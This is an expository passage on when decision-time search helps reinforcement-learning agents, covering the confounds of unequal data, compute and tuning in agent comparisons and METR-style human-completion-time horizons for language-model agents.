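As with the chess puzzles, a high score without search leaves little room for a gain. In Sokoban, the network alone solved 85% of the levels, so search could solve at most another 15%. The size of a gain is also a poor guide to its reliability. In Minipacman, every run with search beat every run without it, though the gain was only 3.2 points. In Hero, runs without search ranged from about 14,000 to 37,000, so the gain of −0.3 is indistinguishable from zero.

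### Tree depth and larger budgets

Hamrick's team also varied how deep the search tree could grow during training. They limited it to one, two, three or five steps, or left the depth unlimited. They kept the number of simulations the same and then tested the network without search. In the table below, a positive correlation in the third column means deeper trees tended to produce a better policy. The last two columns come from trained agents that were given different numbers of simulations at test time.

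| Task | Gain from search | Correlation with tree depth in training | Correlation with test budget, learned model | Correlation with test budget, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 67.4 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Go | 44.5 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Humanoid | 12.3 | −0.01* | 0.32* | 0.48 |
| Sokoban | 11.9 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Ms. Pacman | 7.5 | 0.52 | −0.23* | 0.97 |
| Cheetah | 5.2 | −0.14* | 0.25* | 0.76 |
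| Minipacman | 3.2 | −0.88 | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hero | −0.3 | −0.27* | −0.12* | 0.08* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Tasks where deeper trees helped training also tended to gain more from search at test time. The rank correlation is about 0.8, much stronger than the correlation for γ. Lookahead is therefore a more promising explanation than discounting, but eight tasks are too few to be sure, and weaknesses of MuZero could affect both measures.

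A high correlation also doesn't mean that a task needs deep search, because it measures how consistently the score rises with depth, not how much. Even in Sokoban and Go, a tree two steps deep was enough to train a reasonably good policy. The experiment concerns the search that produces an agent's training targets, so it doesn't measure lookahead depth, k, which concerns the search an agent needs when it acts.

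Another variation limited the depth to which the search compared actions, and beyond that depth simulations followed the learned policy. On every task except Go, comparing actions only at the first step trained the network about as well as comparing them throughout the tree. Comparing only first actions resembles the GORP algorithm with k = 1, but with a learned policy in place of random play.

Giving trained agents larger search budgets helped in Acrobot and Sokoban but hurt in Minipacman. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator made larger budgets more useful, although the median improvement over the ordinary agent was only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

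An accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if the value estimates are poor. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to evaluate each of the five actions once. Even with the true simulator, the agent did much worse than the network's policy alone. The researchers suggest that the value estimates are less accurate after actions the policy rarely takes, which breadth-first search tries as often as the others.

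How an agent distributes its search over an episode also affects its success rate. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares one large search at the start of an episode with repeated small searches. On Push-T, the agent succeeded in 67.4% of episodes with the large search and 36.1% with the small ones. On PointMaze, it succeeded in 77.1% with the large search and 89.6% with the small ones, even though the small searches examined a total of only 1,920 action sequences per episode, compared with 9,000 for the large search.

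The gain from search can also depend on how familiar a task is. Hamrick's team trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the true simulator, search helped more when the agent had trained on fewer mazes. This gives some support to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied situations make search worthwhile. Even with a large search, these agents performed well below agents trained on an unlimited supply of mazes.

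### Different agents on similar tasks

A comparison of two newer continuous-control agents shows how much the gain from search shrinks when a policy learns to imitate the search, as MuZero's does. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated values. BMPC, introduced in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), builds on TD-MPC2 but trains the policy to imitate the search. Both agents search only three steps ahead.

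Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, tested trained versions of both agents with and without their planners. All the tasks in this table use 1,000-step episodes:

| Task | TD-MPC2, network alone | TD-MPC2 with search | BMPC, network alone | BMPC with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 551 | 595 | 564 | 587 |
| Hopper Hop | 383 | 493 | 445 | 404 |
| Dog Walk | 298 | 933 | 930 | 937 |
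| Humanoid Run | 65 | 344 | 458 | 528 |
| Humanoid Walk | 142 | 899 | 930 | 917 |
| Mean of eight tasks | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 |

On Humanoid Walk, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 757 points and lowered BMPC's by 13. The task and its length were the same for both, so the difference must come from the agents. On average, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 290 points and BMPC's by 5.

The ranking of tasks by gain from search also differs between agents. MuZero gained far more from search on Acrobot than on Humanoid, while TD-MPC2 gained much more on the humanoid tasks than on Acrobot. The task versions differed, since MuZero's Acrobot had sparse rewards and its humanoid only had to stand. On the standing task, Chang and colleagues report that the planner raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757, though both figures include the planner's effect on training data.

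A policy trained to imitate the planner can still benefit from search. On eight tasks from HumanoidBench, a harder collection, search raised BMPC's average score from 428 to 769. Much of that gain came from one high-scoring reaching task, but search also raised the score on a maze task from 121 to 349. On eight robot-manipulation tasks, however, BMPC succeeded 83% of the time without search and 58% with it. Spieler and Behnke used only three training runs per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

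The earlier bound on value errors, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) also derives for agents of this kind, doesn't explain why a three-step search can help so much. With γ = 0.99, it guarantees only a 2% reduction in their influence. TD-MPC2's large gains may therefore come partly from a policy network that doesn't fully use the value estimates.

The largest recent comparison covers 103 tasks. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, tested TD-MPC2 with its planner, with its own policy alone, and with a separate network trained to imitate the planner:

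| Task collection | Decisions per episode | Policy alone | With search | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 500 | 560 | 820 | 623 |
| Meta-World | 100 | 82% | 84% | 87% |
| ManiSkill2 | 100 | 48% | 65% | 19% |
| MyoSuite | 100 | 18% | 40% | 35% |

DMControl has the longest episodes and the largest gain, 26% of the maximum score of 1,000. But the gains on the other three collections are 2, 17 and 22 percentage points, even though all three have 100 decisions per episode. The ManiSkill2 figures are especially uncertain because they cover only four tasks.

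Replacing the policy also changed the gain from search on the same tasks. On MyoSuite, search beat TD-MPC2's own policy by 22 points but the imitation network by only 5. On ManiSkill2, the imitation network did worse than the original policy, so the advantage of search grew from 17 points to 46.

Goh and colleagues then had the agent use the imitation network in familiar states and search with the planner in states that looked unlike its earlier experience. On DMControl, one setting used the planner for 18% of decisions and scored 785, recovering about four fifths of the difference between the imitation network and constant search. Searching at every fifth step scored 743. On MyoSuite, searching at every tenth step matched constant search.

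The team also disturbed the simulated bodies with noise, pushes and changes in gravity. With the same setting on DMControl, the share of decisions that triggered the planner rose from 18% to 45%, even though the episodes didn't get longer. But the planner's advantage over TD-MPC2's own policy didn't grow. It was 226 points with the disturbances and 260 without them.

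## Unequal data, compute and tuning in comparisons of agents

Most published comparisons of planning with direct action use two separately trained algorithms, which may differ in training data, computation and how carefully their developers tuned them. Any of these differences can give the planner an advantage that grows with task length, even if more training would have worked as well as planning.

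### Stopping training too early

Researchers usually give every agent the same sample budget, such as a million steps, which contains fewer episodes when episodes are longer. Suppose a planner masters a task in 500 episodes and a policy learner in 2,000, whatever the length of the episodes, and each agent's success rate rises steadily until then:

| Episode length | Episodes in a million steps | Planner | Policy learner | Gap |
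|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The planner learns four times as fast as the other agent in every row, and both would reach 100% at all three lengths with 20 million steps. Episode length only determines whether the experiment ends before the slower agent catches up, so the first two rows do not show that longer tasks require planning, even though they appear to.

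Dong's team saw something similar on simulated robots, where adding search stopped helping once the model-free agent had trained for long enough. In their survey of model-based learning, Moerland and colleagues write that agents with a learned model tend to need less experience than model-free agents but level off at a lower score. A benchmark could therefore rank the model-based agent first after a short run and second after a long one.

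The stopping point can also change the ranking of two planners. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) trained agents to cross a grid of four connected rooms. Two of the agents did background planning with a learned model. One simulated a step forward from a stored state, and the other simulated a step backward to a state that could have led there. The backward planner learned faster at first, but by 2,000 episodes the forward planner had caught up with a model-free agent, while the backward planner was slightly behind.

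Van Hasselt's team ran their main experiment on 26 Atari games with a very small sample budget. They compared SimPLe, a model-based algorithm, with Rainbow, a model-free version of deep Q-learning that stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly (*experience replay*). SimPLe had achieved good scores after about 100,000 interactions per game, or two hours of play. It learned a model to predict the games' images and trained its policy entirely on play generated by that model.

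Rainbow's usual settings were meant for 50 million interactions. The team made three changes:

- Rainbow trained on a batch of 32 stored transitions after every interaction, instead of after every fourth.
- It began learning after 1,600 interactions instead of 20,000, which would have been a fifth of the whole budget.
- Its training targets used 20 observed rewards instead of 3.

The retuned agent matched SimPLe's final median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It did better than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. It also needed less computation, since it replayed 3.2 million stored transitions while SimPLe generated 15.2 million imagined ones.

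Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected replay to be competitive. If an agent uses a model only to imagine steps from states it has visited, and the model perfectly reproduces the transitions the agent has seen, it generates the same training data as replay. An imperfect model used in this way should not do better. But SimPLe used its model only for training, so the result concerns background planning and doesn't show what a search before each action would have added to either agent.

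A learning curve plotted against episodes can hide differences in how much data each agent used. Moerland and colleagues point out that some papers use such plots even though the model-based algorithm takes many more samples per episode. For example, a planner that queries a simulator 50 times before each of 100 actions uses 5,000 simulated steps per episode in addition to the 100 real ones. Those simulated steps require only extra computation if the planner learned the simulator from its own experience, but if the experimenters supplied the simulator, the steps also give the planner information that the other agent never received.

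Whether simulated steps are counted matters most for tasks with a long shortest solution and no reward before the end. In the 20-press puzzle, a million steps allow 50,000 attempts, so an agent that never repeats a sequence has about a 5% chance of finding the solution. A planner with a simulator can find it before its first real press, but has to try about half a million sequences on average. The planner would therefore have a very large advantage on a graph of real steps, but almost none if the graph also included simulated steps. With ten presses, both agents would easily succeed within a million steps.

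Stopping training early also affects the other two measures of horizon. The best training discount factor rises with the amount of data, so a γ suited to a long run can hurt an agent's performance in a short one. An agent may also need several steps of search to correct an undertrained value function, but only one step if the function is well trained. The lookahead depth that researchers measure after a million training steps therefore depends partly on that training length.

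Experimenters can reduce the problem by training both agents until their learning curves flatten, or by reporting the performance gap at several training budgets. When they vary episode length, they should compare the agents at equal numbers of steps and also at equal numbers of episodes.

### Search has to be paid for at every action

Equal data can still leave the agents with very unequal amounts of computation. Chang and colleagues timed four algorithms on the same hardware for a million steps of HalfCheetah, a simulated running task:

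| Algorithm | Search before each action? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 10 hours |
| MR.Q with ten value functions | no | 16 hours |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 45 hours |
| MRS.Q | yes | 53 hours |

MRS.Q, the team's own searching agent, took more than five times as long as MR.Q, mostly because of the search. Before each action, its planner runs six rounds of search, evaluating 512 candidate sequences of three steps in each round and improving the candidates between rounds. That is 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 predicted steps per action, or about 9 million in a 1,000-step episode. MRS.Q has a small lead over MR.Q on the Gym locomotion tasks when both agents use the same amount of data, but MR.Q, which does not search, might have improved with another 43 hours.

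Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020), in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, fixed the total time instead and varied the number of simulations before each action. The time budget had to cover searching, acting and training the network. They gave the agent, a version of AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, an exact model and tested it on the control tasks CartPole, MountainCar and RaceCar (in which a car has to drive to a ball).

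An intermediate number of simulations did best on every task. This was 8 for CartPole, with 500 seconds in total, and 32 for both MountainCar and RaceCar, with 150 and 270 minutes respectively. The team attributes the need for more search to MountainCar's sparser reward and RaceCar's larger set of actions rather than to the tasks' length.

On RaceCar, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32 and 93 with 128. After 93 episodes with 128 simulations, its policy looked similar to the one it had after 170 episodes with 32. The agent learned more per episode with more search, but it ran out of time. With 16 simulations, the policy became confident quickly but scored worse, probably because shallow searches produced unreliable training targets.

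Each setting had only three runs, and search affected both the training data and the actions, so the results don't isolate the gain from search. They do show that more search can reduce performance even with an exact model, because it leaves less time for learning. Moerland's team notes that an earlier benchmark of algorithms with learned models found a similar trade-off. In that benchmark, planning further ahead may also have stopped helping because errors compound over a long rollout, which is one reason planners often look only a few steps ahead.

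The team also cites a theoretical result in which the number of real steps an agent needs can fall in inverse proportion to its search depth, while computation rises in proportion to that depth. Doubling the depth can then halve the data needed, but it doubles the computation. An experiment that counts only data will show the reduction in data but not the extra computation.

### Exchanging training for search in Hex

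Experiments on the board game Hex measured the rate at which training can replace search. Two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots in the process. Every network trained with searches of 64 positions, or *nodes*. Jones then tested a selection of the 9 × 9 snapshots with 1 to 512 nodes per move.

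At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold amount of search compute, until the search had shrunk to a single node. In a formula,

search compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18,

because 10^1.18 ≈ 15. If the size of the network stays the same, replacing a 64-node search with a single node requires about 34 times as much training.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because a search has to improve only the current move, whereas training has to improve play in every position the agent might encounter. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues relies on the same reasoning.

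Whether 34 times as much training is expensive depends on how often the agent will play:

total compute = training compute + number of moves × search compute per move.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses some of Jones's data, estimates that each node takes about 4.12 million arithmetic operations for one of the networks. Suppose that network takes 10¹⁵ operations to train and needs 64 nodes per move, and that another 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations of training would reduce this to one node. That would save 63 nodes, or 260 million operations, per move, so the extra training would reduce total compute after about 130 million moves.

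An agent reaches 130 million decisions after 1.3 million episodes of 100 decisions each, or after 13,000 episodes of 10,000 decisions each. If the exchange rate between training and search stays the same, longer episodes favour training over search when computation is counted, because the agent searches at every step but trains only once.

The exchange rate comes from one game on one board size. Every agent learned from searches, so the rate doesn't show how well an algorithm that never searches would do. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar improvements with more training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding is separate from the exchange rate.

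Jones's results on different boards show that fixing the amount of training compute can distort a comparison of short and long games. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, which amounts to about 118,000-fold from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. With the same training compute, each increase in board size lowered the best rating by about 430 points relative to perfect play, over the range where more training still helped. Agents on larger boards would therefore have more mistakes left for search to correct. These extra mistakes would not be evidence about game length alone, because larger boards also have more moves per turn and far more positions.

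### A gain that disappears when compute is matched

When errors compound, a difference in computation can be mistaken for an effect of horizon. Suppose again that a single error ruins an attempt, and that an agent without search errs on 1% of decisions after 10 hours of computation. A second agent with the same training spends another 40 hours on search, which lowers its error rate to 0.2%.

Now give the search-free agent those 40 hours for more training, and suppose its error rate falls in inverse proportion to its training time. Five times the training then also gives an error rate of 0.2%:

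| Decisions required | No search, 10 hours | Search, 50 hours | No search, 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 81.9% | 81.9% |

The first two agents differ by 0.8 points on one decision and by 45 points over a hundred decisions. When both use equal computation, they do not differ at any length.

The result depends on how much the extra training time lowers the error rate. If the error rate fell only with the square root of training time, the search-free agent would reach 64% on a hundred decisions, and search would still lead by 18 points. If more training did nothing, search would lead by the full 45 points. An experimenter therefore has to run the third agent to learn how much of the gain remains.

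Matching computation can conflict with matching data, since more training often means more experience. One way to avoid this is to train more on the same experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a replay-based agent and a background planner improved similarly in a small maze as they made more updates per real step. Eventually, further updates on the stored data may bring little improvement. If search still has an advantage at that point, the advantage holds for that amount of data but perhaps not for a larger amount.

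Computation can also become unequal through the way an experiment lengthens its tasks:

- For a planner without a value function, the required search depth rises with γ. If experimenters raise γ and deepen the search to match, the planner gets more computation on the "longer" task, while the policy uses the same amount per action.
- If a planner may search until it finds a solution, its computation can grow exponentially with solution depth. Without a common time limit, the comparison is as uneven as the one between tree search and the trained network in Sokoban.
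- A fixed search budget can have the opposite effect. With five actions, 3,125 sequences cover every possibility five steps ahead, but six steps require 15,625. A task that needs six steps may show no gain from the smaller search and wrongly appear not to need search at all.

To compare agents fairly, researchers would plot the score against total computation, including the search used to gather training data and the search used after training. They would also report how many decisions the agent will make after training, because which option uses less computation depends on that number.

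### Settings chosen for one agent

The Atari comparison depends on tuning as much as on data. Rainbow's original settings worked poorly at 100,000 interactions, and three changes put it ahead of SimPLe. But van Hasselt's team adjusted only Rainbow and compared it with SimPLe's final scores. The experiment shows that the model-free baseline could be much stronger than it had looked, but SimPLe might also have improved with more tuning.

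The number of settings a team tries can decide a comparison by itself. Suppose every randomly chosen setting of an algorithm gives a score spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best of n attempts then averages

100 · n/(n + 1),

which is 50 for one attempt and 91 for ten. Two identical algorithms would appear 41 points apart if one team tried ten settings and the other tried one. The ranking of different algorithms can also flip. One that always scores 60 beats this algorithm on average when each gets a single attempt, but loses when each gets two, because the best of two averages 67.

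Planners have many settings. The planner in MRS.Q has nine, including its search depth, the number of candidate sequences and the amount of randomness in them. Three values for each would give 19,683 combinations. If developers tune these settings separately for long tasks but keep the baseline's γ and training targets fixed, the planner's advantage will probably grow with task length.

A baseline can fall behind on long tasks because of a single setting, such as the number of steps in its targets. On the combination lock, replacing one-step targets with 64-step targets recovered much of the lost performance without any search. Van Hasselt's team increased the number of steps from 3 to 20 but made other changes at the same time. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of setting separately in MR.Q, the search-free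 agent which Chang's team later used to build MRS.Q.

MR.Q normally uses three observed rewards in each target and predicts five steps ahead when it trains its internal features. The table shows how its score changed when the team reduced either number to one. Gym scores are relative to TD3 (an older model-free algorithm), DMControl scores are in thousands of points, and Atari scores are relative to human performance, so only the signs and rough sizes of the changes are comparable across columns.

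| Change to MR.Q | Gym | DMControl | DMControl from images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step targets | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| One-step feature prediction | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

One-step targets barely affected performance on DMControl but seriously reduced it on Atari. A team that tuned on Gym would choose one-step prediction and then lose a third of a human-level score on Atari. The best number of steps therefore depends on the benchmark, and a comparison that tunes it for only one agent can favor either agent.

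In their main comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q with the same settings on all 118 environments and ran the competing algorithms with their developers' default settings. MR.Q had the highest average on both versions of DMControl and came slightly behind the best specialised model-free algorithm on Gym. On Atari it scored lower than DreamerV3, which trains its policy on simulated futures and used 40 times as many parameters. However, DreamerV3 failed to learn the dog and humanoid tasks in DMControl.

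Fujimoto's team concluded that planning and simulated experience may be unnecessary on these common benchmarks, and that search may reliably help only in more complex settings, such as Go. But each algorithm's default settings work better on some benchmarks than others, because they reflect what its developers tuned for, and Fujimoto's team could design MR.Q with all four benchmark collections in mind.

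Chang and colleagues also used one group of settings for MRS.Q, on more than 50 tasks, with a million steps of experience and ten runs per task. HumanoidBench appears twice because its simulated humanoid can have hands or not:

| Tasks | MR.Q, no search | MRS.Q, with search | TD-MPC2, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| DMControl | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
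| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

MRS.Q used γ = 0.99 and a three-step search throughout, so neither setting explains why its lead over MR.Q ranged from −0.03 to 0.27. MRS.Q also has ten value functions, compared with two in MR.Q, and several smaller changes, so its lead can't be attributed to search alone.

With its standard ten value functions, MRS.Q beats MR.Q on three of the four benchmark collections, but with two it would lose on all four. MRS.Q uses the lowest of its value estimates, which keeps the search from favouring states that one function overrates. Reducing the number of functions from ten to two lowered its scores by 0.63 on Gym, 0.04 on DMControl, 0.18 on HumanoidBench without hands and 0.40 with hands. A paper that had tested only the two-function version could have reported that search harms performance on all four collections. A fairer comparison would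 also give MR.Q ten value functions, which would lengthen its run from 10 hours to 16.

The two agents' discount horizons also differed on HumanoidBench. MR.Q held each action for two simulator steps and MRS.Q for one, so the same γ gave MR.Q a horizon twice as long in simulator steps. Chang's team chose the longer hold for MR.Q because it scored slightly better that way. This was reasonable tuning, but it also halved the number of decisions MR.Q made in an episode of a given length.

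Episode length also complicates the Gym scores, because in some tasks it depends on how well the agent performs. On HalfCheetah, where episodes always run to the time limit, TD-MPC2 scored 11,188, fairly close to MR.Q's 12,939. On Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode and its rewards, TD-MPC2 scored 297 and MR.Q scored 10,223. An agent that can't stay upright has both short episodes and a low score. TD-MPC2's poor Gym average is therefore weak evidence about whether planning helps on long tasks.

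*Which Model to Trust* (2021) criticizes the wider literature on similar grounds. Model-based algorithms often differ in both their models and their reinforcement learning methods, so it is unclear which caused an improvement. The paper's benchmark therefore compares different models across six control tasks.

The search depth in a well-tuned agent is also a poor measure of the lookahead a task requires. Chang and colleagues chose three steps to keep the search manageable and to limit model errors, and neither reason depends on how far ahead an action's consequences lie. MRS.Q has at least four numbers that could be called its horizon, and none of them changes when the episode gets longer: a discount horizon of 100 decisions, three-step targets, five-step feature prediction and a three-step search.

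Moerland's team tried not to favour a particular amount of search when tuning the AlphaGo Zero experiment. The researchers looked for settings that worked on all three tasks without knowing how many simulations each run was using. As alternatives, they mention tuning every version separately, which shows each at its best but takes a lot of computation, and testing every version on random settings from the same ranges, which shows how sensitive it is to the settings. In a test of horizon, either procedure should give both agents the same number of attempts at every task length, including the short ones.

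### Data efficiency as a reason to plan

A defender of planning could object that these corrections remove the advantage that makes it useful, which is that it needs less experience. A real robot wears out and can cause damage while it learns. If a planner performs well after 100,000 steps and a policy learner needs ten million, the planner is better for anyone who can collect only 100,000. No one trains to convergence on the hardest tasks, so performance after a realistic amount of training may be all that matters.

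*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that learning how an environment works takes fewer samples than learning a policy. A decision-time planner can also learn its model before anyone specifies a reward and then use it for any goal, although the planner is much slower to act. An agent that only stores a policy would have to learn again for each new goal.

But the claim about samples can't hold for every task. Suppose the reward is always to the left, and a screen in the background shows a complicated film. The policy only has to encode "go left", but a model that predicts everything the agent sees would have to learn the film. A model that predicts only what affects the reward could avoid this, but the agent would first have to find out what that is.

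Van Hasselt and colleagues argue more specifically for search at decision time. Replay can only repeat past experience, and in a complex environment the agent has probably never been in its present state before. A model can still simulate several futures from that state. In the four-room grid, their agent searched ahead with a model it was still learning and used its current value estimates to score the end of each search. Deeper searches reduced the total number of steps it needed to complete 100 episodes. Using a model to choose actions may also be safer than using it to generate training data. When a false prediction leads to a real action, the result can expose the error, whereas a policy trained on that prediction would treat it as something that had happened.

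That experiment shows that search can help an agent learn from less experience. But the grid is small enough for the agent to store the right action for every square, so search would eventually add nothing. Data efficiency is useful for choosing an agent for a given amount of experience, but it doesn't establish that the task requires search at the moment of decision. An advantage that vanishes with more training is evidence against such a requirement. An agent that uses a model only for background planning can also learn from less experience, so a comparison needs a third agent that trains with the model but acts without search.

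Researchers can still use data efficiency to test the effect of horizon fairly if they measure how much experience each agent needs to reach the same score. In the example with 500 and 2,000 episodes, the policy learner needs four times as much experience as the planner at every length, even though the gap in scores at a million steps goes from 0 to 50 to 15 points. Longer tasks would make planning more valuable only if that ratio rose with length. If the ratio still rose when the policy learner had the same computation and equally careful tuning, long tasks would favour planning because it needs less data, even if a fully trained agent no longer needed to search.

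## Horizon and planning in language-model agents

In reports that AI agents can finish "a week's worth of work", the week is the time a skilled person would need. This *human completion time* is now the most common measure of task length in news coverage of AI. Headlines also call it a "time horizon", but it differs from the discount horizon, episode length, solution depth and lookahead depth.

### How METR measures human completion time

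METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the standard method. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of thirty times the original speed.

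To find an agent's horizon, the researchers

1. pay professionals who know the field, but not the particular task, to attempt it, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as its length, t;
2. let the agent attempt each task about eight times;
3. fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to t;
4. read off the length h at which p is 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which simplifies to

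p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The team found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 8-hour tasks, 94% of 96-minute tasks and 20% of 200-hour tasks. The 40 hours are a person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

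OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study.

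The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates, because few people have spent weeks on a test task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were off by as much as the usual spread between people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

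A horizon also applies only to the kind of task on which it was measured. Faisal cites calculations that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% success horizon on the companies' own work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

### Why human time is neither a step count nor a search depth

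Kwa and colleagues also timed outside contractors and the code's maintainers on the same software problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The shortest solution was the same for both groups, so the difference must come from what they knew and how they worked. The AI agents' success rates were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'.

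The experimenters set the length of seven of the original tasks, all in machine-learning research, at eight hours. These tasks have no natural end because a better result is always possible. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Human time here is more like a time limit than a required number of steps.

The measures can disagree about the same task. Labelling 5,000 photographs at six seconds each takes a person more than eight hours and requires 5,000 decisions, but none of them affects the others, so one step of lookahead is enough. A difficult chess problem might take a strong player twenty minutes and require only one move, but choosing it requires looking many moves ahead. Converting 400 files by hand could take a person a day, but an agent can write and run one script to do it.

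Human time is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. Using results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

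Kwa's team examined failed runs by two older models and attributed only 4 of GPT-4's 31 and 6 of o1's 32 to poor planning or poor choice of tools. The largest change was in repeated failed actions, which accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that horizons grew partly because agents recovered better from mistakes.

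METR's curve also invites the compounding-error arithmetic used earlier for solution depth, with minutes in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, so that

p = 2^(−t/h).

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. People don't fit this formula well. In Kwa's data they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses in which the success rates of leading AI models also fell more slowly than a constant risk would predict. Ord has since concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on.

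The paper argues that a curve across many tasks cannot establish this. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of 1 hour on one kind and 10 hours on the other. Its overall success rate on one-hour tasks is 72%. If the overall risk of failure were constant, the rate on ten-hour tasks would be 3.6%, but it is 25%, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier kind. The risk appears to decline although it is constant within every task. So the curve can't show whether late decisions are harder than early ones, and it gives even less information about how far ahead the agent must look when making each decision.

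### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

A longer task usually produces a longer record of earlier actions and results, which can cause failures of its own. *The Horizon Gap*, which classifies 1,547 papers on language-model agents, separates three properties that researchers often run together:

- *long-horizon* describes a task that requires many successive decisions;
- *long-context* describes a model that can attend to a large amount of text at once;
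- *long-term memory* describes a system that keeps information available at later steps or in later sessions.

Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory can each occur without the others. An agent that summarises its progress after every step can complete a long task with a short context. A model with a very long context may still start every conversation with no memory of the last one. A chatbot that remembers a user's dietary preferences has long-term memory even if it only answers one-line questions.

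Memory is part of the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. According to the survey, the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness. A human-time horizon therefore measures the model and harness together.

### Adding steps while adding almost no text

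In its table-operation experiments, *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* tries to separate the number of steps from the amount of text. The small model trained only on four-operation chains again chose between two possible calls at each stage, but it now saw the contents of only the two most recent tables, so its input hardly grew as the chains got longer.

The third column of the table gives the share of correct choices when the researchers placed the model at a correct point in the chain. The fourth is calculated from the third, on the assumption that a single mistake makes the whole run fail.

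| Required calls | Average input (tokens) | Correct choices | Completions expected if every mistake is fatal | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 396 | 98.8% | 19.0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 8 | 405 | 94.4% | 12.6 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| 16 | 430 | 91.9% | 5.2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

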